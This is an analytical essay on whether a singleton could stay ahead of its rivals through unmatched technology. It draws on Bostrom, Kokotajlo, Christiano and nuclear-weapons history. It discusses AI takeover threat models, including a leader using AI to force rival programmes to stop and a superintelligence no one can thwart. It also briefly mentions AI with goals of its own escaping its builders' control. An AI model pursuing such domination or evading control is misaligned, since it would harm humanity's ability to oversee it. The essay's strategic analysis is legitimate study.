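# Could a singleton stay ahead through technologies its rivals cannot copy or anticipate?

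## What is a singleton, and why would it need technology that rivals lack?

A singleton is a hypothetical world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who came up with the idea, borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In his note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he writes that the agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

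Bostrom notes that a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within its reach. A colony could arm itself, or pursue research that Earth had banned, and so become the kind of threat that a singleton, by definition, can prevent. The definition depends on causal contact, so Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided they are too far apart to affect one another.

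Nothing in history has come close to being a singleton. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), a US Marine Corps journal article that uses the word mainly for a future AI decision-maker, observes that every empire and state so far has been temporary and none has extended to all of civilisation. Bostrom still thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he calls the question open. He points to the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, but extrapolating such a trend is weak evidence of where it will end.

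### Singletons that need no lead

As Bostrom uses the term, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that nobody could thwart. A world whose cultures had all come to accept the same fundamental values would also qualify, since he counts the people and their shared values together as an agency in a broad sense.

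His oddest case is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor one another well enough, holdouts do better by joining, so it spreads to everyone. If the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate action worldwide, the world is then a singleton, even though nobody rules it.

A singleton formed by treaty, shared values or a self-enforcing code needs no technological lead. States that merge by agreement jointly hold all existing weapons and laboratories, so they have to police defectors but have no rival to stay ahead of. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes a singleton as a regime that has solved the major problems of global coordination, and stresses that many human wills could shape such a world together. The argument about unmatched technology therefore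 applies only to singletons that an actor forms and keeps against opposition.

The distinction is not always clear. In the same paper, Bostrom imagines a front-runner in AI using the extra time its lead provides to bring about global coordination, perhaps as a singleton, and so permanently block the launch of more efficient but less desirable AI.

### How large an advantage is decisive

For an actor that does face opposition, the usual standard is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in Takahashi 2023, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*). The advantage needed depends on the opposition. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world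 in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that an actor might be able to destroy the world well before it could rule it, because ruling may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn.

On Bostrom's wording, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could take over the world. Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, prefers a stricter reading, in which the actor must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

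The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is a useful test case. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly rebuilding its small stockpile while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another commenter, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Neither claim can be checked, but if Lumifer is even roughly right, the monopoly fell short of Takahashi's standard, because the Soviet Union could still have made a serious response.

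The case also shows why it helps to distinguish between gaining a lead, having one large enough to dominate, and keeping it. The United States certainly gained a lead, but the two commenters dispute whether it was large enough to dominate. It did not last, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Those four years were the American *head start*, the calendar time by which a leader reaches a capability before its nearest rival. The *capability gap* is the difference in what leader and rival can do at the same moment. A head start of any length can come with a huge gap or hardly any.

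Takahashi argues on mathematical grounds that a would-be singleton needs orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else. To dominate opponents, an actor has to predict what they will do, and the computation this takes often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The benefit from extra computing power then grows only logarithmically. If each further step of foresight takes ten times as much computation as the last, an actor with ten times its rival's computing power sees one step further ahead, and an actor with a thousand times as much sees three. The conclusion is less secure than it looks, because some contests don't depend on prediction. Also, as Takahashi acknowledges, the computation needed for some prediction problems grows only polynomially, and extra computing power helps more with those.

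In practice, a decisive strategic advantage requires overcoming rivals' nuclear deterrents. A state with a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, can deter even a much stronger opponent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build superintelligence, argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Under subnuclear dominance, a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways while nuclear deterrence still held. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, because it would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy.

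### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rivals with weaker tools exist, or could arise later.
2. Rivals eventually copy or counter the technologies they know about.
3. Lasting supremacy over them therefore requires either capabilities that stay beyond their reach, or the power to stop them from acquiring those capabilities.
4. Sufficiently advanced AI could supply one of these, or both.

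If all of this holds, an actor with such AI could form a singleton and keep it against opposition.

The premise that rivals exist is hard to dispute, and the words "or could arise later" make it harder still, because even an actor that had beaten all its current rivals would have to worry about laboratories not yet founded.

The claim that rivals catch up depends largely on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology to others by trade, publication, imitation, espionage or the movement of people. Takahashi simply assumes that others come to share an invention after a certain time and that temporary imbalances of power settle back into equilibrium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons specific to AI. Catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it, partly because followers can use the leader's models. Current cybersecurity also cannot prevent a state from stealing a model, although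 the thief still needs the skill to use and improve it. Bostrom's paper on openness adds that when developers publish their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in their access to computing power and data, which tightens the race and lowers the probability of a singleton.

Even if rivals eventually catch up, the delay matters. Bostrom also points out that copying even a freely published idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a time. If a leader needs only two years to achieve its aim, a rival that takes five years to catch up will be too late to stop it.

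To stay supreme, a leader must therefore either out-invent its rivals indefinitely, with capabilities they never manage to reproduce, or turn to *denial*. Denial means using force, control of supplies or surveillance to keep rivals from acquiring a technology. Bostrom's 2005 claim was about denial. He wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in the areas essential to its security. His claim doesn't require the technology to be mysterious, since rivals might understand it perfectly well and still never get the chance to build it.

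The "dominance doctrine" also ends with the leader denying rivals the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of this doctrine on statements by AI developers and strategists. In this scenario, a leader automates AI research and its lead widens. It uses the AI to develop new weapons and defences, then forces every other AI programme to stop, by threat or by attack. The paper also describes a milder version from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Once clearly ahead, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for a non-proliferation regime.

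A leader that relies on secret invention has to stay ahead of every rival's research year after year. Denial requires only a temporary lead, large enough to act on, but the leader must then find and stop every rival, including any that are hiding. In practice the two strategies may overlap. Closing down a nuclear-armed state's AI programme by force presumably takes some capability that the state cannot counter at the time, so denial might have to begin with a technology that its target did not expect.

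AI matters here because it might speed up invention. In a passage quoted in Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine far better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build even better ones. Good called the result an *intelligence explosion*, and the term now means a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects that a national project racing to superintelligence would, by default, automate AI development first and then the development of other technologies that confer a decisive strategic advantage. These technologies need not be weapons; the paper asks whether extremely effective persuasion and propaganda might be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe superintelligence as a means of accelerating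 all later military innovation.

This strategy assumes that the actor stays in control of its AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rejects it partly because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction both foresee enormously powerful AI, but they disagree about whether anyone can control it. If nobody can, a singleton might still form, since Bostrom's list includes a machine that nobody can thwart, but the actor that built the machine would not be in charge. Other writers expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without ever producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the rest.

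### What "out of reach" can mean

A rival may know about a technology but be unable to build it. For example, states that secured the supply of uranium could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, regardless of what other governments knew about the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues, who give this example, think advanced AI chips now have similar strategic importance.

Or a rival may see a technology at work, and even use it, without being able to learn how it works. Hoffman describes an AI project that rents out its system as a service while keeping its algorithms secret. He thinks this protection could fail in two ways. A rich competitor could use the rented AI to develop another AI. And if the project can't fully conceal its methods, competitors may do "catch-up" research into approaches they know to be effective faster than the leader can explore untested ones.

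A technology is most completely protected when rivals do not know it exists. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for weapons of this kind when they write of "unknown unknowns" beyond today's foresight. Public-key cryptography was once a real example of such a hidden technology, on a smaller scale. It lets anyone encrypt a message with a key that its owner has made public, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed that this was possible in 1970, and he and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had developed the technique by about 1973. GCHQ did not make their work public until 1997, according to *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a tribute from its American counterpart, the NSA.

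By then Britain had long since lost its monopoly on the idea. In the 1970s the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman arrived at it without knowing of the work at GCHQ, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* recounts. GCHQ therefore had the idea to itself for only a few of the more than twenty years it kept the secret. This is an example of *independent rediscovery*, in which a rival reaches the same technology through its own research, without copying.

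## How could a head start of months become a gap that rivals cannot close?

GCHQ had public-key cryptography to itself for a few years, which is an ordinary head start. According to KatjaGrace's summary of chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, the leading project in the historical races Bostrom reviews was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom's argument for a decisive lead in AI doesn't require a longer head start, but it does require a great deal to happen in that time.

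### The lag and the takeoff

Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability the *takeoff*. If the takeoff takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before the runner-up begins, because the usual lag between projects is longer than that. If it takes years or decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, with none ever overwhelmingly ahead. A takeoff lasting some months could have either outcome.

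A runner-up may end up far behind even if it starts its takeoff before the leader has finished, because progress may accelerate during a takeoff. Bostrom treats an AI's rate of improvement as effort (*optimisation power*) divided by difficulty (*recalcitrance*). At first, human engineers supply most of the effort. At the *crossover*, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and from then on each gain in capability also adds to the effort behind the next.

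One of Bostrom's illustrations puts numbers on this. Suppose that outside effort is constant, and that capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. Write *I* for the system's capability and *c* for the outside effort. If the system gets easier to improve in proportion to its capability, then after the crossover

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

In Bostrom's model, capability next doubles in 7.5 months instead of 18, and it grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, so its assumptions must fail before then, as Bostrom acknowledges.

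If a rival follows exactly the same path six months behind, the leader is about 26% more capable than the rival when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader's capability has grown a thousandfold from there, the rival is at just under four times the crossover level, so the leader is about 260 times more capable. The rival is still only six months behind and would reach the same level if nobody interfered, but the leader can use its advantage during those six months.

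This result depends on improvement getting easier. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by a fixed multiple. A six-month lead then makes the leader 64 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.3 times as capable if it doubles every 18 months.

Bostrom gives several reasons why improving an AI might get easier around human level. A system that could read with understanding at machine speed might absorb the Library of Congress in weeks. A project whose software ran on a single PC could multiply its hardware thousands of times for about a million dollars. He concedes that a project already using supercomputers could not scale up so cheaply. This limit looks more important now than when he wrote in 2014, since the leading AI systems already learn from much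 of the internet and run in enormous data centres.

In *Superintelligence 6*, the previous post in the same reading group, the organiser sets out Bostrom's argument for a fairly fast takeoff and says she doesn't think it holds. It matters whether she is right, because, as *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out, the speed of the takeoff is Bostrom's main reason for thinking that a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

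Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leading cyclist but spares those riding behind. A cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front, and Bostrom suggests that a follower in technology can similarly fall too far behind to benefit from imitation. If so, imitation would erode a small lead more effectively than a large one.

### Big jumps or many small steps

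For one project to get further ahead than usual, it has to progress very fast while the others progress more slowly. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether to expect this in blog posts in 2008. Hanson thought that innovation consists mostly of many small steps, which teams share, sell and copy as they go, so no team would keep enough of them private to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

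According to KatjaGrace, Hanson thinks the dispute is about whether there are "architectural" innovations, meaning single innovations with a large effect. He doubts that such innovations exist because in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. Getting many details right mattered more. His experience is relevant but old, since he left the field in the early 1990s, long before the neural networks behind today's AI.

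Yudkowsky's answer drew on human evolution. A few million years of changes to the brain gave humans abilities that chimpanzees never approached, and chimpanzees gained none of the benefits through trade. He also thought the economy was a poor guide because people had never been able to redesign researchers' brains. An AI that improved its own design would also improve its ability to make further improvements.

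The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is arguably the sort of architectural innovation that Hanson doubted. But the Google researchers who developed it published it in 2017, and their competitors adopted it, much as Hanson would have expected.

In the comments under her post, KatjaGrace asked why feedback should produce an explosion in intelligence when it doesn't in finance, where people invest money to get more money. SilentCal replied that improving one's own cognitive architecture would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to anyone from a premodern society. This is a reasonable defence of a large speed-up, but a weaker defence of a speed-up in one place, because many countries shared in modern growth.

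In a 2020 investigation, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years of progress it was worth at the previous rate. Ten events clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure. They included the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive. The researchers sought out likely examples, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

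These jumps show that one invention can be far better than everything before it, but they don't show that its owner will stay ahead for long. The bomb was one of the largest jumps on the list, but the American head start lasted only four years.

### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader might not need a sudden jump. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, accepted for the sake of argument the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Even then, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would be in a position to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

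He started with military history. He claimed that since the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about 30 years would have been enough to take over the world. Using the Elo system for rating chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time, he estimated that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also claimed that a single warship of a new type could defeat a whole fleet of the old one. On this view, the great powers failed to conquer the world because several of them were always near the lead and kept each other in check.

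If technology moves faster, the same 30 years of progress fits into less time:

- 3 years × 10 times the normal pace = 30 years of ordinary progress
- 0.3 years × 100 times the normal pace = 30 years of ordinary progress

A head start of 0.3 years is less than four months. Kokotajlo thought gaps of about a year between technology projects were normal, so by this arithmetic a project with an ordinary lead could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

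The leader would still have to keep its methods secret for that long. Kokotajlo expected this to be easier than in the past, because spying depends on people. A spy still has to get hired, win trust and rise through an organisation, and faster research does not speed this up. If stealing a design takes a year, the design is one year out of date at the ordinary pace of research, but at ten times that pace it is behind by what would once have been ten years of progress. He added that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

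Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would guard its secrets better, because a whole economy has far more places to leak from and would have to keep its secrets for decades. He said he wasn't especially confident about this, since AI might also make spying easier.

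In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and stop sharing their discoveries while still using everyone else's. The front-runner begins a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut this to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but at his stated pace of 10 to 100 times, they come to only 5 to 50 years. He may have had a higher speed in mind by that stage, but on his stated figures the low end falls well short of 30.

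The 30-year benchmark is also shaky. A commenter on the post objected that Germany's army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because industry in 1910 couldn't have supplied it. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe first and used its resources, though he later allowed that the commenter might be right. Another commenter pointed out that his examples were large countries, which start out much closer to dominating the world than a company does. A project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for about one part in 100,000 of the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had commanded an even smaller share of the resources of the region he conquered.

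### Can a project afford to keep its inventions to itself?

Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had borrowed, thought that a small group would normally lose to a large one. He had already argued in 2014, in a guest section of KatjaGrace's post, that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. The group will usually sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

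A commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that an AI would not need to outproduce the world if it could steal from it, or take control of a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to keep stealing without serious consequences. He was more worried about a sudden change in which resources are valuable. If AI research capacity abruptly became the most important resource, a company that had owned 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely too, because it would have to take everyone else by surprise.

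In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Christiano applied the same reasoning to secrecy. Companies let others use their inventions because they get paid, and they spend the money on further invention. A project that hoards everything gives up that income, but it still has to pay for chips, energy and other firms' private technology. Its competitors trade with one another and grow faster. Christiano added that if the project's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products.

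Kokotajlo replied that hoarding only has to last a few years, and that investors or a parent company could pay for it. Google's parent company was then funding the AI laboratory DeepMind at a loss of roughly a billion dollars a year. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that this would still work if AI research absorbed a tenth or more of the world's output, because even Google could not spend that much without some quick profits. Kokotajlo accepted that a private hoarder's lead might then shrink as its funding fell relative to its rivals'. But he said a government could tax the booming economy to fund a secret project, whose budget would grow along with everyone else's.

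Wei Dai also suggested that a private company could rent out its AI as a service, the arrangement Hoffman describes, and so profit from the technology while keeping it to itself, much as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo agreed. In his paper on openness, Bostrom mentions that whoever first knows a market-changing technology has become possible can also profit by trading on that inside knowledge, without selling the technology.

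Secrecy costs money, and may also make it harder for a laboratory to hire the people it most needs. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and Bostrom thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do.

Christiano and Kokotajlo also disagreed about computing power. Kokotajlo had suggested that a project with more of it than the others could pull ahead for as long as its funds lasted. Christiano took this to mean more than all the others combined. He said that in a world that spends a large part of its income on computers, such a project would already be a large part of the world economy, and so a "coalition of states" rather than a project. He also considered a project that merely had more computing power than any single competitor. If scale alone gave it an enormous advantage,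 he said, that would imply a gigantic market failure, which he considered possible but in need of an explanation. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant this smaller lead, and that he wasn't sure whether it implied a market failure.

Weaker projects might also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that they could keep their discoveries from the leader, because a coalition covering much of the world has far more members who might leak or sell secrets than a single corporation does. Christiano questioned whether the leader would gain much from this advantage, because other companies also keep technology private and charge for its use, and a leader that refuses to sell anything has less money to buy their technology.

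Christiano and Kokotajlo came closest to agreeing about states. In a remark that Kokotajlo later quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. *counter considerations on ai arms races* treats the idea that AI could give an existing superpower a decisive strategic advantage as a separate thesis that needs its own defence. It is easier to defend than the equivalent claim about a company, because a superpower starts with an army, a tax base and a sizeable share of the world's output. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight its government, because it might take control from within through lobbying and activism aided by advanced AI.

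### The mistake in the arithmetic

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts to innovate ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

If rivals produce 100 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 300 that they lack, the leader is three years ahead. If general progress then speeds up tenfold, the rivals produce 1,000 ideas a year and can cover the same 300 in less than four months, without stealing any. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 private ideas. The arithmetic in the 2019 post was correct for a leader who is three years ahead *after* the speed-up, but a leader who was three years ahead before it will usually have a smaller lead afterwards.

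In his *Review*, Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project hoards its ideas and relies only on its own, the capability gap widens while the head start stays the same, as in Bostrom's illustration.

If only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and the rest come from public research, most of the acceleration comes from research that speeds up the leader and its rivals equally. The technological gap between them still grows slightly, but the time rivals need to reach the leader's current level shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

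He still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it. He also lists forces that might lengthen a lead. For example, a known front-runner attracts talent and investment, and a large company can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. In the comments, he maintained that spies would probably fail to keep up with AI research, but he was no longer sure that this would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking. He guessed that it would probably be enough if one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but he doesn't derive that figure from anything.

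Forecasts of rapid progress don't by themselves show that a leader would pull further ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, but this could happen across the whole world without lengthening anyone's head start.

### A speed-up that rivals do not share

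The argument depends on the leader alone having a speed-up, at least for a while. In a simple example, a leader and a rival both work at the ordinary pace, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader then builds an AI that multiplies its rate of progress, and the rival eventually gets the same speed-up. The table shows how far ahead the leader is once both have sped up, in years of ordinary progress.

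| When the rival speeds up | Both reach 10 times the ordinary pace | Both reach 100 times the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment as the leader | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One month later | about 1.3 | about 8.8 |
| Six months later | 5 | 50 |

If the rival has to build the AI itself, it speeds up six months after the leader, which at a hundredfold pace leaves it 50 years of ordinary progress behind. If it gets the AI when the leader does, the gap doesn't grow, however fast both go. For the gap to reach Kokotajlo's 30 years, the leader would have to keep a hundredfold speed-up to itself for about three and a half months, or a tenfold speed-up for more than three years.

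These figures favor the leader because they don't account for delays in turning faster research into usable technology. One of Kokotajlo's commenters pointed out that an aircraft company sent 30 years into the past would struggle to build its aircraft, because it would lack the materials and parts that other firms supply. Similarly, an AI company could be decades ahead in software and still depend on the chips and factories available to everyone.

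The leader also has to pay for its computing power without helping rivals speed up their own AI research. Wei Dai proposed selling AI as a service, but said the company would need controls to stop customers from using it for AI research.

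## What would stop rivals from copying a new technology?

Wei Dai thought a company selling AI as a service would need controls on its customers, but such controls close only one route to its technology. Rivals can also steal the designs, hire the designers, take a finished machine apart, or do the research themselves. In past cases, these other routes have taken anywhere from a few weeks to several decades.

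### How long rivals have taken

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six strategically important technology races of the twentieth century and the year each country succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union took the first two places in all six.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
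| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

Subtracting one year from another is crude. The first American satellite, for example, reached orbit less than four months after Sputnik.

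The lags are also weaker evidence about copying than they seem. Most runners-up had started their own programmes before the leader succeeded, so a short lag may only mean that two countries started at about the same time. A long lag may mean that the runner-up was in no hurry. China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union, but for much of that time it had no serious human spaceflight programme.

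The length of the lag also depends on what counts as the same technology. The hydrogen device that the Soviet Union tested in 1953 was far less powerful than the American one of 1952 and worked differently. The Soviet Union tested its first real equivalent in 1955, which would make the lag three years instead of one. Bostrom chose technologies that countries raced to develop, so his table leaves out any that only one country ever built.

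### Secrecy

Only secrecy protected GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography. The technology needed no factory or rare material, so anyone who thought of it could use it. American researchers published equivalents of GCHQ's two main schemes only two and four years after GCHQ devised them, without any leak. The mathematics was open to everyone, and the spread of computer networks gave outsiders the same reason to look for such schemes.

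The idea of an atomic bomb also occurred to many people. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that teams in several countries foresaw how much it might matter and tried to build it. The United States could still hope to keep secret how to make one.

The United States largely failed to keep its work on the atomic bomb from Soviet intelligence. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, mentions a new batch of about 3,000 pages of stolen material. A physicist who joined the Soviet department for atomic espionage after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes. In June 1945, a few weeks before the first test of the plutonium bomb, Klaus Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of it. Fuchs was a German-born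 physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb.

American officials disagreed widely about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science administrators, had warned in 1944 that a capable country could do it in three or four. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

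The historian David Holloway has estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. His estimate fits with the bomb that Soviet scientists tested in 1951, which was their own design and was lighter and more powerful than the one based on Fuchs's description. With perfect secrecy, then, the American monopoly might have lasted about six years.

In the 1960s, the American government tested how well secrecy still protected the design of the atomic bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes this test, called the Nth Country Experiment. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified sources. In about three years they had a credible design. However, they never had to build it, and they knew from the start that such bombs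 worked, which nobody at Los Alamos knew in 1943.

Secrecy has sometimes protected a weapon even after an enemy captured it. From the 670s, the Byzantine navy sprayed enemy ships with a burning liquid, Greek fire, through metal tubes called siphons. According to the Byzantine chronicler Theophanes, the Bulgars captured 36 siphons and a stock of the liquid early in the ninth century, but there is no record that they used them. The historian Alex Roland has suggested that the Byzantines divided the knowledge among several groups. Under such an arrangement, nobody would have needed to know both the recipe and how to heat and pressurise the liquid.

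The evidence that secrecy kept rivals from copying Greek fire is thin. The Bulgars had no great navy, so they may have had little use for a naval weapon. Arab forces got some of the same effect without the recipe by making their own incendiaries from petroleum. Secrecy can also cause a technology's owners to lose it, because the few people who know how to make it may not pass on the knowledge. This seems to have happened to the Byzantines, since there is no sign of Greek fire when crusaders attacked Constantinople from the sea in 1203 and 1204.

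### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some knowledge, called *tacit knowledge*, is hard to steal because people learn it by practice and cannot fully put it into documents, blueprints or code. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it.

In a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied the role of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design. They looked at how Los Alamos turned known physics into a working bomb, interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, and compared the histories of the countries that got the bomb later.

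The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated how many people they would need. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the relevant nuclear physics was already known in 1943. The people were needed for work such as casting large blocks of explosive without cracks or bubbles, shaping plutonium, and getting detonators all around a sphere to fire at almost the same instant.

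By the time of the interviews, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they said they still relied on judgement acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and watching how tests turned out. One called a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 percent of the predicted figure. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen.

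Weapons designers have a motive for saying that their work depends on experience, because this strengthens the case against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the problem, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The later programmes are better evidence because some tried to copy a bomb that had already worked. The dates here come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

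| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's description and other stolen documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no full design |

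The Soviet team had a detailed diagram of the American atomic bomb and all the resources Stalin could give it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people. Officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. However, the stolen material let them pursue fewer approaches at once, since they knew which ones had worked.

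Britain had people who had helped design the original bomb, and they compiled a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them most of the work. But nobody in the group had taken part in every stage or knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. An early plan for Britain's whole atomic research establishment called for fewer than 400 staff. But by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

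Pakistan may have received even more help. American officials said that China gave it the complete design of a successfully tested bomb, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master the implosion system.

The development times in the table can't establish how much tacit knowledge matters. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. France, with no design to copy, took as long as Britain, which had veterans of Los Alamos. Either the veterans' experience saved less time than one might expect, or differences in money, materials and urgency hid the saving. Hydrogen bombs complicate the comparison further, because three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb made the step faster than it had.

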